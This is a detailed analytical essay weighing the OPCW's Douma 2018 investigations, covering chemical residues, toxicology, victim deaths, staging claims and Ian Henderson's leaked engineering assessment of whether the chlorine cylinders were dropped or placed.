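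The argument resumed shortly before publication. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* reproduces emails of 5 July about a sentence that apparently described the concentrations as trace levels. The team leader, Sami Barrek, removed it, saying that the interim report should have the same level of detail throughout. One colleague warned that readers would now take the mere detection of these compounds as proof of a chemical attack. Another also saw the opposite risk, that people would use the word "trace" to dismiss the results, and suggested saying that the team was still assessing "the significance of trace levels". The report the OPCW (2018) published on 6 July gave no indication of quantity, and the first colleague's warning proved right within days, when news outlets reported that inspectors had found chlorine.

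The final report met some of these complaints. As Al-Bab points out, the word "high" disappeared and the cylinders became a "possible" source. But the FFM still said it based its conclusion on the "levels" of the chlorinated compounds, which it did not publish. The Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019), a paper by a panel of critics, objected that without figures for both test and background samples, nobody could exclude ordinary background contamination. In 2019 this was a good objection. The panel also reported that the investigators had quantitative results and had left them out. The published tables do give amounts for chloride, such as 13,000 parts per million on the thread of the Location 2 cylinder and 1,100 on a kitchen wall downstairs, but chloride is common in nature. For the organic markers, the tables give either no quantity or only the word "trace".

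A low concentration alone is not a reason to discard a marker. Chlorine gas had two weeks to disappear, and Al-Bab cites an analysis by the investigative group Bellingcat suggesting that traces were to be expected. The important comparison is between levels in the building and levels in its surroundings. An inspector who used the name Alex reportedly maintained that the building's levels were no higher, but he had supplied no figures when Al-Bab wrote. His objection is reasonable for some compounds. Dichloroacetic and trichloroacetic acid were found in the street debris as well as at the crater, and they can form when active chlorine reacts with ordinary soil or sewage. The later results contradict him on the phenols, because the more heavily chlorinated ones were found near the cylinder but not in the street or the control.

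The IIT's argument therefore depends much less on the amount of each compound than on which compounds appeared where. It is a better argument than the FFM's, but it would be easier to check with numbers. The chemistry section of the OPCW's 2023 report gives none for the phenols, except the ratios in the test on wood, and does not define a "reportable" level. The IIT has answered the critics' doubt about background contamination, but not their complaint about missing data.

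### New chemistry and one chemist's judgement

The pairing of bornyl chloride with trichlorophenol was not in the scientific literature at the time of the attack. According to the IIT's expert, it became known through the FFM's own investigation. The individual reactions were already known. The OPCW's scientific advisers had discussed bornyl chloride in 2016, and the inspectors sampled pine because of it. Because the pairing was new, deliberate forgery is much less plausible. A forger in April 2018 would have had to plant a signature that chemists had not yet described, in wood that inspectors might never have sampled. But the signature also had no record of use outside this case, so its support comes from known reactions and from the laboratories that worked on the case.

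The argument about tetrachlorophenol's fourth chlorine atom relies on older published studies of how strongly chlorine gas and bleach react with phenols. The IIT wrote only that bleach producing this compound "has not been scientifically documented", which means that the reaction had not been reported, not that an experiment had failed to produce it. A laboratory could have treated similar concrete, cloth and paint with bleach and looked for the compound, but the IIT describes no such test.

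Several laboratories measured the residues, but one unnamed chemist, who consulted colleagues, interpreted the results. The chemist concluded that bleach could hardly have produced the same pattern, based on a judgment of how difficult the faking would have been. It would have required different strengths of bleach in different places, repeated treatment of walls and bedding, and separate treatments for the wood, all in a city under bombardment. This assessment is persuasive, and the IIT found no evidence that anyone had done any of these things. But it addresses only staging in which people bring empty cylinders and fake the residues. Chlorine from a cylinder that someone had carried into place would leave the same compounds as chlorine from one that fell, so the residues cannot show how the cylinders arrived.

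### No nerve agent

Laboratories found nothing to support the early reports of sarin. They detected no nerve agents or their breakdown products in the environmental samples or in blood plasma from people who said they had been exposed. The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019) noted that this contradicted what some parties to the conflict had alleged. The OPCW's second team reviewed the data, agreed and did not pursue the possibility that sarin was used.

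Finding no residue is stronger evidence against sarin than against chlorine. Sarin decomposes fairly quickly, but its breakdown product, methylphosphonic acid, is stable, and so are some manufacturing impurities. Nerve agents also bind to an enzyme in the blood and remain detectable there for some time. The laboratories looked for this binding and found none. They did detect traces of two chemicals that the Convention controls. Both have ordinary uses in textiles, one as a surfactant and the other as a flame retardant.

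The OPCW's sample list entry for the paint behind the bed at Location 4 includes a detector reading with the military codes for sarin, mustard gas and the nerve agent VX. This was the one false alarm, since neither laboratory found any of the three in the paint chips. The plasma samples came from survivors, so they cannot show what the dead had inhaled. The samples from the building where the victims died are better evidence, and they contained no sign of sarin.

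## How the victims died

The deaths became harder to explain once sarin was excluded. Chlorine has a strong smell and stings the eyes and throat, so people usually notice it in time to get away. Yet 43 people died at Location 2, many with heavy foam at the mouth and nose, and most of those on video lay only a few metres from a way out. The inspectors who wrote the first draft of the interim report thought the foam looked more like the work of a nerve agent. The laboratories had found none, so the inspectors considered whether an undetected poison had killed the victims or the deaths had nothing to do with chemicals. The IIT later concluded that gas from the roof had filled the building before people could leave, which is a fairly good explanation for their failure to escape but a weaker one for the foam.

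### The count of 43

The death toll of 43 comes mainly from witnesses. According to the OPCW's 2019 final report, three bodies reached the hospital on the night of 7 April and 40 more the next morning, and several witnesses independently gave the total as 43. The inspectors also received 43 names. The IIT counted 17 women, 10 girls, 9 boys and 7 men, so more than four-fifths were women and children.

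Other witnesses gave much higher numbers. In the OPCW's first draft, one estimated 150 deaths from chemicals and another described helping to bury more than 300 people linked to the attack. A list of names is a far better basis for a death toll than guesses from a night of bombardment. Video supports a slightly lower minimum. The inspectors counted about 33 bodies being carried out of the apartments, and Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) put the number in the building at 34 or more.

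It is less certain that all 43 died inside the building. The IIT places every death at Location 2, but the FFM wrote only that most of the dead appeared in images of the building and the street in front of it. Some of the FFM's witnesses described bodies in nearby streets and basements. One also said six people died at the hospital, and the FFM did not say whether they are among the 43.

### An hour with the toxicologists

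On 6 June 2018 four OPCW staff members met four outside experts for about an hour. WikiLeaks later released the minutes, which Al-Bab's *Douma investigation* quotes at length. The OPCW staff were team leader Sami Barrek, laboratory head Marc-Michael Blum, health and safety head Soumik Paul and an official whose name WikiLeaks blacked out. Three of the experts specialised in medical protection against chemical weapons, and the fourth was a bioanalytical and toxicological chemist.

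The staff first asked what they could learn from exhuming the victims, particularly whether the bodies might show exposure to chlorine. The experts advised against exhumation, partly because the victims had been buried for two months. The staff then showed them photographs and open-source videos and asked whether the symptoms fitted chlorine. The staff also described the reported events, the symptoms witnesses had mentioned and how quickly these had begun.

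According to the minutes, the experts were "conclusive" that there was "no correlation between symptoms and chlorine exposure". They said that foam caused by pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) would not have appeared in the three or four hours between the attack and the videos, and that people were highly unlikely to have gathered in piles in the middle of apartments so close to cleaner air. The experts could not name another chemical that fitted. Their chief offered two possibilities, a real chemical attack or a propaganda exercise.

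The unnamed official wrote the minutes from notes and memory and circulated a draft on 20 August, almost eleven weeks after the meeting. Blum objected to parts of it. He pointed out that the experts were not forensic toxicologists and had seen only open-source images. He thought they had raised the idea of staging mainly because the circumstances of death did not match chlorine, and much less because the corpses looked arranged. The official replied that the experts themselves had made the point about propaganda, and kept it in more neutral wording. Blum accepted the central finding that the symptoms did not match the chemicals the official had listed.

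The first draft of the interim report took the same position and added two arguments. The first was that the foam was white or cream, whereas the secretions caused by choking agents are typically pink with blood. The second was that a low dose of chlorine would have acted too slowly to produce the scene, while a very high concentration would probably have suffocated people before fluid could build up in their lungs and produce foam.

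The FFM consulted five more experts before its final report. They thought the positions of the bodies suggested that something had incapacitated people very quickly, and they found the foam thicker than ordinary airway secretions. People with foam lay right beside people without it. The experts thought a wide range of chemicals could have caused such signs, so the FFM did not name one.

That report did not mention the June meeting. The Courage Foundation's panel of critics, which had seen evidence of the consultation, called the omission a matter of concern. Al-Bab replied that the published conclusion broadly agreed with the June experts, who could not identify a chemical either. This is too generous to the OPCW, because failing to identify the chemical leaves chlorine possible, whereas the June experts had said that chlorine did not fit. The FFM had good reasons to give limited weight to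 an hour's discussion of videos, but it should have reported the experts' opinion and explained why it set it aside.

### The new toxicologist

The IIT asked a toxicologist who had not taken part in earlier assessments to review the case. The toxicologist received anonymised accounts and data from 55 people whom the FFM or the IIT had interviewed, including survivors, rescuers and others at the scene. The anonymity was meant to protect the witnesses and reduce bias. The review was not blind, however, because the toxicologist also read the FFM's report and the task was to compare the accounts with the symptoms expected from chlorine, which is a less demanding test than an open diagnosis.

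The toxicologist found the accounts consistent with the rapid release of a large dose of chlorine. According to the OPCW's 2023 report, fluid builds up in the lungs within three to four hours at 25 to 50 parts per million, severe breathing trouble begins abruptly above 50, and people die within minutes above 400. The IIT estimated that the concentration at Location 2 was at least 1,000 parts per million, but didn't give a source. If these thresholds are right, the June experts were wrong to think that three or four hours was too short for fluid to build up.

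The IIT gave a less complete answer to the objection that a high dose kills before foam can form. It explained that chlorine's reaction with moist tissue can produce foam with or without a pink tint. It also cited a post-mortem description of a fatal chlorine exposure in which frothy fluid filled the windpipe, but the citation gives no dose or survival time to compare with Douma. Some victims may have lived long enough in weaker gas for fluid to collect, which would also help to explain why others beside them had no foam. The IIT did not try to establish whether this happened to individual victims.

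Investigators also disagreed about what the images showed. The first draft reported no pink in any of the secretions, while the IIT saw some that were pinkish or brown. The IIT attributed the clouded eyes of many victims to chlorine burns, but the FFM's consultants had noted that eyes also cloud after death. The IIT listed constricted pupils, a well-known sign of nerve agent exposure, among the symptoms without explaining how chlorine would cause them. It relied on the laboratory results to argue against a nerve agent.

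The IIT conceded that none of the symptoms was exclusive to chlorine and that they might not be conclusive in isolation. It relied on the symptoms being consistent with the residues, the spread of the bodies and the other evidence. This reasoning is sound, but it means that the medical evidence cannot prove chlorine exposure on its own.

### A building that filled from the top

The building's layout does more to explain the deaths. The cylinder lay on a third-floor terrace, above a second-floor room. One central staircase served all the apartments but did not reach the basement, so anyone going from the basement to the upper floors had to come out at street level and go back in through the main entrance.

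Specialists independently produced the IIT's two models of the gas flow. Both used computational fluid dynamics, which divides a space into small cells and calculates how gas moves between them. The specialists varied conditions such as the weather, the direction of the cylinder and whether doors and windows were open. In the model of escape routes, people in the third-floor apartment almost certainly could no longer get out after about 20 seconds, because the gas had filled the stairwell. The same was true on the second floor after 60 seconds. In all the simulations, the gas reached a lethal concentration on every floor within three minutes. An hour later it had almost gone from most of the exits, and only a low, non-lethal concentration remained at the entrance.

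This last result agrees with the rescuers' accounts. More than an hour and a half after the attack, the smell on the ground floor and in the basement was so strong that the rescuers could stay for only a few minutes, but they survived.

The models are based on the assumption that the cylinder released its chlorine at the roof. They show that such a release could have killed everyone inside, but they cannot prove that it happened. A video from about an hour after the attack supports the assumption. It shows frost on the cylinder, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly and chills the metal. The published description of the models lacks the detail an outsider would need to check them. It gives no quantity of chlorine, and it states both that the specialists varied how full the cylinder was and that every simulation released the same amount at the same rate.

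The first draft of the interim report contained a passage on gas sinking down the stairwell. Al-Bab found that the passage was missing from the second draft and from both of the FFM's published reports. Critics accused the OPCW of cutting material that undermined its case, but this cut removed one of the best explanations for why so many people had died in one place.

### Why people climbed

Because chlorine sinks into basements, Syrians learned during the war to go upstairs in a gas attack. A 2014 FFM report mentions a warning over hand-held radios to do this. During bombing they needed to go down instead, and on 7 April the people of Douma faced both gas and bombs. Those who smelled gas in the basement could stay, run into a street under fire, or go upstairs, which at Location 2 took them towards the source of the gas.

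Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 3* reproduces a survivor's account to journalists. He said he was in the basement when the house was hit at about seven. He ran outside, feeling dizzy, while women and children ran into the house, not knowing that gas from above had filled it. The account would help explain why so few of the dead were men, although it comes from one person.

The IIT thought the advice to climb probably explained why most of the bodies were on the first and second floors and the stairs. Survivors had either reached the roof or gone west, away from the tunnel to the hospital. According to the first draft, people who met the gas on the stairs would have turned round and left. Some evidently did, but the street was under bombardment and witnesses saw a yellow-green cloud there as well as on the ground floor, so the air outside was not clearly safer.

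This explanation is difficult to combine with the models. If every floor was lethal within three minutes, the gas would soon have stopped people from going up as well as coming down. The victims on the upper floors must have started to climb almost at once, or have been upstairs already. Both are possible, but the IIT did not reconstruct the minutes after the impact in enough detail to show which happened.

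The piles of bodies that troubled the June experts are weaker evidence than they seemed. People had moved some of the dead between videos, so the piles on film may not show where the victims collapsed. People trapped in an apartment by gas on the stairs might also have huddled together. The FFM's consultants saw no sign that the victims were trying to escape or cover their faces when they fell, which fits a sudden, very high dose better than a slow leak.

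### The claim that the bodies came from elsewhere

At an informal UN Security Council meeting in January 2020, Russia and Syria maintained that nobody in the building had been gassed and that others had brought the bodies there. Maxim Grigoriev, head of the Foundation for the Study of Democracy, a Russian organisation, told the meeting that his evidence included testimony from 10 residents of the building and 300 people living within a kilometre, according to a United Nations (2020) record.

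Bellingcat objected that no witness interviewed by journalists or the OPCW soon after the attack had described bodies being taken to Location 2. The first draft includes a separate summary of the 13 interviews that inspectors held in Damascus, where witnesses had little to fear from supporting the government's version. Several of those witnesses denied that there had been a chemical attack, but the summary does not mention bodies being moved there. The later testimony deserves less weight because it first appeared almost two years after the attack and was presented by an ally of the accused government.

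The IIT tested the claim against rigor mortis, the stiffening of muscles after death. It saw fully stiff bodies in daylight video of their removal on 8 April and inferred that the people had died about nine to 16 hours earlier. The FFM dated the video to about 8:30 a.m., roughly 13 hours after the attack. The estimate therefore puts the deaths between about 4:30 p.m. and 11:30 p.m. on 7 April, a period that includes the attack.

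The IIT gave no source for this range. Full stiffness can last a day or more, so 16 hours is too precise as an upper limit. Even so, the evidence counts strongly against the idea that the bodies were several days old. It can't rule out that they were the bodies of people who died elsewhere in Douma that same day, when bombs were falling across the city.

Witnesses and medical staff identified no injuries from blows, bullets or shrapnel, and the IIT found none when it reviewed the videos. The FFM also saw no external trauma, apart from one man with blood, dust and foam on his face. Victims of an airstrike would normally have visible wounds. People who had suffocated in smoke or dust might not, and some hospital staff blamed smoke or dust for the breathing trouble they saw that night. The IIT's toxicologist accepted dust as a possible cause of the mild cases but thought it unlikely to have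 produced the foam.

To stage the scene, someone would have had to find at least 34 men, women and children who had died within hours of each other without visible wounds. They would then have had to carry the bodies into the building before the first videos of that night, under shelling that kept rescuers away until after nine. This is physically possible, but the only support for it is the late testimony, and the IIT could not obtain any concrete information from Syria or other states to corroborate it.

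Video cannot fully replace a medical examination. Clothes, carpets and blankets hid parts of the bodies, and a camera cannot show internal injuries. Many of the dead had wet hair in rooms that looked dry, which the FFM's consultants tentatively attributed to heavy sweating. The order of events is also hard to establish from the videos. The FFM described the pooling of blood under the skin, which increases in the hours after death, as "early" in the indoor videos and more advanced in the street video. Yet it dated the indoor videos to the same time as the street video or up to three hours later. In their first draft, the inspectors recommended asking a forensic pathologist about the time of death, but the published reports do not name one among the experts consulted.

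### Burial without autopsies

The investigators received no autopsy records. Witnesses told the FFM that victims were buried on 8 April in a mass grave with others killed in the fighting. Several witnesses did not know where the burial sites were. By the time the inspectors entered Douma, the bodies had been underground for almost two weeks.

The OPCW abandoned its plan to exhume the victims partly because of the time that had passed. According to its first draft, the inspectors also thought, once the laboratories had found no nerve agent, that exhumation was too likely to reveal nothing. The June experts had given similar advice. Dan Kaszeta, a chemical weapons specialist, had also said in Middle East Eye's *Chemical watchdog looks to exhume bodies in Douma probe* that exhumed bodies could not prove the use of chlorine.

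These reasons are sound for chlorine, but investigators could have learned other things from the graves. Al-Bab reports that the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics critical of the OPCW, suggested that the dead were captives whom rebels had murdered. Investigators could still test part of that theory by examining skeletons and DNA to check whether the people in the grave were the named residents and whether they had fractures or bullet wounds. The remains could not show whether the victims had been smothered, and after so many years they would be very unlikely to show what the victims had breathed.

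## Dropped or placed: the leaked engineering assessment and the later calculations

The staging hypothesis depends on how the two cylinders reached the buildings, which neither the residues nor the bodies can show. In an engineering assessment dated 27 February 2019, Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector whose role in the investigation is disputed, concluded that both cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from aircraft. His assessment is the most serious technical case against the OPCW's findings. It relies on an assumption about drop height that readers can check with school physics.

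### Henderson's argument

The paper is 15 pages long and marked "OPCW sensitive", according to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*. It is a summary that omits the simulations and most of their data. Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* says the technical drawings in the leaked copies are illegible. Henderson credited the work to an "engineering sub-team", which EA WorldView, a news and analysis website, says was based at two European universities.

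Henderson began with two hypotheses, that an aircraft had dropped the cylinders from an unknown altitude or that people had placed them by hand. He used a computer to simulate the impact of a falling cylinder and compared the results with what inspectors had seen and measured. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW document* (2019) reports that he used the same data as the outside experts the FFM had hired.

At Location 2, Henderson thought the hole and the cylinder did not match. The crater in the terrace measures 66 by 50 centimetres, and the steel bars in the concrete are bent down into the room below. The cylinder lay with its front end in the hole, and its head had little visible damage. In his simulations, a falling cylinder went right through the slab. He also found that only a vertical or nearly vertical impact would have made such a crater, according to the news video *Leaked OPCW report finds Douma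 gas attack likely staged*. He considered whether the cylinder had first hit the corner of the terrace wall and lost speed, but rejected this because he saw no matching damage on the rest of the cylinder and because it did not fit the second impact.

Henderson thought an explosive shell better explained the hole. He cited the bent bars, flaking concrete, scorching underneath, a similar crater on a nearby roof and a pattern of fragment marks he called "unusually elevated, but possible". On his account, somebody put the cylinder into a hole that was already there.

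He had other objections at Location 4, where the cylinder lay on a bed and the hole was above the other side of the room. He could find no way for the deformed cylinder to have passed through the hole with its valve intact and its fins bent as they were, or to have bounced sideways onto the bed. One side was flattened, which he thought suited a cylinder that had landed flat on a hard surface better than one that had broken through a roof. The corrosion also seemed too heavy for an object that had been indoors, and he doubted that anyone would load an old, rusty and already damaged cylinder into an aircraft.

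Henderson concluded that there was "a higher probability" of manual placement at both sites than of delivery from an aircraft. He was comparing two explanations and did not call his conclusion proof. Some readers went further. LobeLog's *Did Assad Really Use Chemical Weapons in Douma?* argued that Henderson's paper "punched a hole right through" the FFM's conclusion. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the paper as evidence of staging in a comment for the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Postol Newly Revealed Documents Show Syrian Chemical Attacks Were Staged*.

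### How fast a cylinder falls

The main calculation equates the energy a falling object has from its height, *mgh*, with its energy of motion at impact, ½*mv*². The mass *m* cancels out, leaving *v* = √(2*gh*), where *v* is the impact speed, *h* is the height of the fall and *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air resistance, so a real cylinder lands somewhat more slowly.

| Height of fall | Speed on impact, without air resistance | Why this height matters |
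|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 18 m/s | Slightly more than the drop from the tallest neighbouring building at Location 4 |
| 140 m | 52 m/s | The IIT's minimum for Location 4 |
| 175 m | 59 m/s | The IIT's estimate for Location 2, if the cylinder hit the terrace floor directly |
| 500 m | 99 m/s | The minimum in Henderson's simulations |
| 1,000 m | 140 m/s | The IIT's upper limit for Location 4 |

The IIT hired an expert in terminal ballistics, the study of what projectiles do to their targets, to calculate the cylinders' speed from the damage. According to the OPCW's 2023 report, a cylinder pointing 45 degrees downwards needed a vertical speed of 55 metres per second (about 200 kilometres an hour) to reproduce the crater at Location 2. At Location 4, a cylinder that landed almost flat needed 50 to 60 metres per second to break through the roof.

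These speeds are close to those in the rows for 140 and 175 metres. The IIT's own model, which included air resistance, gave heights of 140 to 250 metres for speeds of 50 to 60 metres per second, depending on the aircraft's forward speed. For a fall of about 1,000 metres it gave 125 metres per second, where the formula gives 140, so ignoring air resistance does not change the comparison much. The strength of the concrete matters more. With a stronger roof in the simulation, the cylinder needed a speed of 72 metres per second, which requires a fall of about 265 metres even without air resistance.

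A cylinder dropped from a neighbouring building would land far too slowly to pass this test. At Location 2, no adjacent building was higher. At Location 4, one building was close enough and higher, but only by 14.1 to 15.6 metres. A cylinder that falls 16 metres lands at about a third of the required speed and, because energy depends on the square of speed, with only about an eighth of the required energy. The IIT also had specialist institutions drop replica cylinders and frames from 16 metres onto a copy of the roof, and a cylinder that landed flat did not break through. So either the cylinders fell from an aircraft, or something else made the holes.

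### The 500-metre assumption

Henderson's written hypothesis allowed for any altitude, but in his simulations the cylinder fell from at least 500 metres. A fall from that height would give it almost three times the energy of a fall from 175 metres, so it would be expected to go through the terrace, as it did in the simulations. Bellingcat pointed out that Henderson had also simulated an impact that matched the damage at Location 2, at a speed well below that of a 500-metre fall. The obvious inference was that the cylinder had fallen from a lower height.

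The IIT's experts made the same criticism, that Henderson's results counted against a drop from 500 metres or more but could not rule out a drop from lower down. The IIT added that he had given no reason for the 500-metre figure.

He could have cited the usual altitude of helicopters in Syria, which Bellingcat accepts was above 500 metres. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Milad Atieh* (2023), the Syrian ambassador to the OPCW went further, claiming that army aircraft flew above 2,000 metres because the armed groups had heavy anti-aircraft weapons. At 175 metres a helicopter is within range of rifles. Bellingcat replied that a low aircraft can also be harder to aim at, especially in the dark. That is plausible, but it does not show what the crew did. The 175-metre figure comes from the damage, on the assumption that the cylinder caused it, so it is not separate evidence that the cylinder fell.

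Atieh also argued that a fall from about 1,000 metres would have done far more damage. The IIT agrees, and therefore treats 1,000 metres as an upper limit on the helicopter's altitude.

### What made the hole in the terrace

The FFM commissioned three studies from experts in three countries, who worked independently. Their fields included munitions, ballistics and building materials. All three concluded that the cylinder had made the crater at Location 2.

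Some of Henderson's evidence for a shell fits a falling cylinder equally well. Steel bars bent into the room show that the force came from above, as it would have with either object. The scorching is weaker evidence for a shell than he thought, because the IIT's specialists found soot on the rim of the hole and on one side of the cylinder. The fire therefore burned after the hole existed and with the cylinder lying over it, which supports the witness who said that somebody lit a fire in the room after the attack.

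Fragment marks are the best way to tell whether a shell or a cylinder made the crater. An exploding shell throws out steel splinters that scar its surroundings. The FFM thought an explosion unlikely because these traces were missing. The IIT found no fragment damage on the lower walls of the terrace and judged that the marks higher up did not fit an explosion at the crater. It also saw no remains of a shell in the photographs. Atieh maintained that shrapnel marks are visible on the walls. Both sides in effect accept this but disagree about where the explosion was, and because the city was under bombardment, it could have been in many places.

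Atieh raised another point that the IIT's chapter on ballistics does not address. Concrete that the FFM took from the edge of the crater contained traces of substances used to make TNT. Atieh called this "conclusive evidence" of an old hole from a conventional weapon, but traces on the surface cannot show when the hole was made or what broke the concrete, and Douma had been under fire for weeks. Still, the result also fits Henderson's explanation, and the IIT should have discussed it.

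Other marks are hard to reconcile with careful placement. The cylinder's paint has a grid of squares that matches a metal mesh on the terrace, which suggests the two collided with some force. The valve had sheared off, leaving its lower part screwed into the neck, whereas a person emptying the cylinder would have opened or unscrewed the valve.

#### The lightly damaged head

Henderson's best point about Location 2, which the OPCW has not fully answered, concerns the cylinder's head. His simulation predicted clear dents where the head met the steel bars. Piers Robinson, one of Henderson's supporters, objects in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, a technical reply to the IIT, that neither OPCW team ever showed the expected dents. He writes that the head is hidden in the images the FFM published from its simulation. He suspects, without offering evidence,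 that the FFM chose unclear images because its results looked like Henderson's.

Robinson overstates the complaint when he writes that the IIT made no attempt at all to compare predicted and actual damage. The IIT's external experts simulated the deformation of the Location 4 cylinder and reported that its flattened side and bent fins matched the simulation. But the IIT did not publish the simulation, and it describes no such comparison for the head of the cylinder at Location 2.

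A steel cradle may explain part of the difference. Each cylinder was found in or near a cradle with tail fins, wheels and a heavy nose. Henderson thought the Location 2 cylinder had never been in its cradle. Inspectors collected a domed steel plate, 20 millimetres thick, from the terrace, and the IIT's specialists identified it as probably part of the nose. If the plate was in place during the fall, it would have hit the concrete before the cylinder's head, and a simulation without it would exaggerate the dents. This is an inference, because the IIT did not publish a simulation with the plate in front of the head.

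Open-source investigators had already examined the cradle. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs events from images, built digital models of both sites and cylinders and published them with the camera positions. Its June 2018 investigation with The New York Times used public material to confirm the use of chlorine, according to Syrians for Truth and Justice, a Syrian documentation group. After Henderson's paper leaked, Forensic Architecture and Bellingcat together checked the dimensions he gave. Bellingcat reports that the rebuilt cradle fitted the Location 2 cylinder perfectly and was almost identical to the one at Location 4. It thought tight metal bands held such cradles on and left no obvious trace. The IIT's munitions specialist wrote that bolts secured the cradles and pointed to bolts on the terrace. The two accounts are compatible if the bolts closed the bands.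 The IIT did not regard the cradle as decisive.

The terrace had also changed before inspectors reached it. The IIT compared photographs and established that somebody had turned the cylinder between 8 and 11 April, and that most of the cradle was missing by the time the FFM visited. A wheel axle had disappeared, and two pieces of cloth had appeared. The IIT called these movements "immaterial" to its analysis. That judgement is fair for the crater, which nobody could move, but less so for the position of the cylinder and its cradle.

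#### Why the cylinder stopped

New Lines Magazine's *A Notorious Syria Conspiracy Theory Is Definitively Debunked* notes that Henderson also questioned why the cylinder had stopped with its valve end in the hole. The OPCW has given two accounts of the impact. In the FFM's account, the cylinder hit the corner of the wall first, which slowed it enough that it broke the floor but did not fall through. One of the FFM's experts instead described it striking the floor directly at 55 metres per second, and the IIT based its simulations for Location 2 on a direct hit.

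The IIT left open whether the cylinder hit the wall first, since the wall is visibly damaged but the damage does not show how much speed the cylinder lost there. If it did hit the wall first, it must have fallen from more than 175 metres, and nobody can calculate how much more. Henderson's 500 metres would then be harder to exclude, but his objection that the cylinder should have gone straight through would no longer be persuasive.

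If the cylinder hit the terrace directly, it is unclear why it stopped in the hole. The IIT's expert found that a cylinder striking at a right angle could perforate the terrace at about 30 metres per second, and a cylinder at 55 metres per second was moving much faster than that. The 45-degree angle probably matters, because the body of a slanting cylinder meets more concrete, but the IIT does not explain the last moments of the impact step by step. It also gives the same figures, 55 metres per second and 45 degrees, for its own expert and for one of the FFM's studies, without making clear whether these were separate calculations.

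### Through the roof and onto the bed

Whether the Location 4 cylinder could fit through the hole depends on a few centimetres. The IIT estimated that the cylinder and its cradle were 167.5 centimetres long before the impact, less than one per cent longer than the 166-centimetre hole. The roof bent the fins and tore the rear of the cradle. Without the part of the fins that stuck out behind the cylinder, the length falls to about 150 centimetres. At that length, there is still a gap between the cylinder's neck and the front plate in which the valve could have survived.

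Henderson had illustrated his objection by laying a picture of the damaged cylinder over the hole, with its front end jutting past the edge. Using the FFM's measurements, Bellingcat found that the cylinder in his picture was about eight centimetres too long, which is enough to make a tight fit look impossible. Bellingcat also thought the torn band and bent fins looked like damage from being forced through a gap.

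Henderson and the IIT agree that the cylinder landed flat. The IIT's experts thought it landed flat on the roof, which gave way, and the long shape of the hole supports this. The undamaged water tank beside the hole suggests that the cylinder had little horizontal speed, and the cracked wall below suggests a hard vertical impact.

Henderson's objection about the rust is his weakest. The cylinder had no corrosion in a photograph of 9 April but was corroded in photographs from 25 April, so it rusted in the bedroom rather than being brought in rusty. The IIT's specialists attributed the speed of the corrosion to leaking chlorine.

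#### The bounce

The OPCW's explanation is weakest for the cylinder's last few metres. Al-Bab's *Syria conflict unanswered questions about Douma chemical attack* (2018) records that in July 2018 the FFM planned to have specialists, "possibly in metallurgy and structural or mechanical engineering", assess how this cylinder had reached the bed. The FFM wrote in its final report that the cylinder continued on an "altered trajectory" after it hit the floor. According to the IIT, it turned in the air after breaking the roof, struck the floor, bounced and turned again, which would explain why it ended up facing the opposite way. A spin around its long axis "may explain" its diagonal path. The experts called all this possible and conceivable but did not claim to have shown that it happened.

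A rough estimate shows why people doubt the bounce. Robinson puts the sideways movement at three metres. To travel that far, an object must leave the floor at 5.4 metres per second or more, even at the best angle, 45 degrees. If the roof had taken all the cylinder's speed, a three-metre fall from ceiling to floor would have restored only about 7.7 metres per second. The cylinder would then have had to keep 70 per cent of its speed in the bounce and leave the floor at 45 degrees, which would be difficult for a heavy steel object on a bedroom floor. It becomes easier if the cylinder kept some speed as it came through the roof, or if it landed on one end and its rotation threw it sideways. But the experts' figure of 50 to 60 metres per second is close to the minimum for breaking the roof, so the cylinder may not have had much speed left.

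Robinson also argued that the bounce should have flattened the fins, and Atieh pointed to unbroken glassware beside the bed. In discussing the bounce, the IIT mentioned a wardrobe damaged only at the top and a shower unit that parts of the cradle seem to have hit, but not the glassware or the force on the fins. It added that the bed was "as unlikely as any other location" in the room. That is true of wherever a tumbling object comes to rest, but it does not address whether the cylinder could have reached the bed at all.

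Even if the cylinder could not have bounced onto the bed, it could still have come through the roof. The first witnesses arrived at about midnight, more than four hours after the attack, and found it on the bed. Al-Bab noted in 2018 that unknown people might have put it there. Nobody has offered evidence of this or a convincing motive for handling a leaking cylinder of that weight. Still, doubt about how the cylinder reached the bed is much weaker evidence against an air drop than doubt about what made the hole would be.

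### Two landings from one height

The two cylinders appear to have landed differently, one nose down and the other flat. The IIT asked an expert in missile trajectories whether the same kind of aircraft could still have dropped both in the same way, and the expert simulated almost 80,000 falls.

The cradle's fins and heavy nose make the cylinder stable, meaning that the air pushes its nose towards the direction of travel. At first the nose swings past that direction and back, like a pendulum, and the swings shrink as the cylinder falls. A cylinder dropped from high up has time to settle and lands nose down. To land flat, it must start at a steep angle and hit something while it is still swinging. The flat landing at Location 4 is therefore another reason to think the drop was low.

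The IIT illustrated this with two falls from 175 metres. In both, the helicopter moved forwards at 10 metres per second and the cylinder left it turning at 20 degrees per second. The falls differed only in the starting angle between the cylinder's long axis and the horizontal. Starting at 101 degrees, slightly past upright, the cylinder pointed backwards after about two seconds and almost tumbled. After about five seconds it was briefly upside down, and then it swung back and struck the roof flat. When it started at 105 degrees, it had not yet swung back when it landed, so it hit nose down.

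Small differences in how a crew pushed out each cylinder could therefore explain both landings. The IIT thought the crew had probably pushed the Location 4 cylinder tail first out of the back of a transport helicopter, which would produce the steep angle and the rotation. An aeroplane would have been moving too fast to match the damage.

This sensitivity also limits what the simulations can prove. With so many combinations of height, speed and angle, some could be expected to match the damage. The match shows that a drop could have produced both holes, which Henderson had doubted, but it cannot identify the drop that took place. The model also simplified the fall, with only two dimensions, no allowance for a light wind, and estimates for parts of the cradles that the impact had destroyed. The expert did check one uncertainty, the amount of chlorine inside, and found that removing almost half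 would not have made the cylinder unstable.

### What it would take to place them by hand

Henderson tested only one of his two hypotheses in detail, that the cylinders were dropped. As Bellingcat observed, he gave reasons to doubt this but no direct evidence that anyone had placed them, and he did not examine how someone would have done so. His doubts about a drop would support placement only if his two hypotheses covered every possibility, but he left out drops from below 500 metres.

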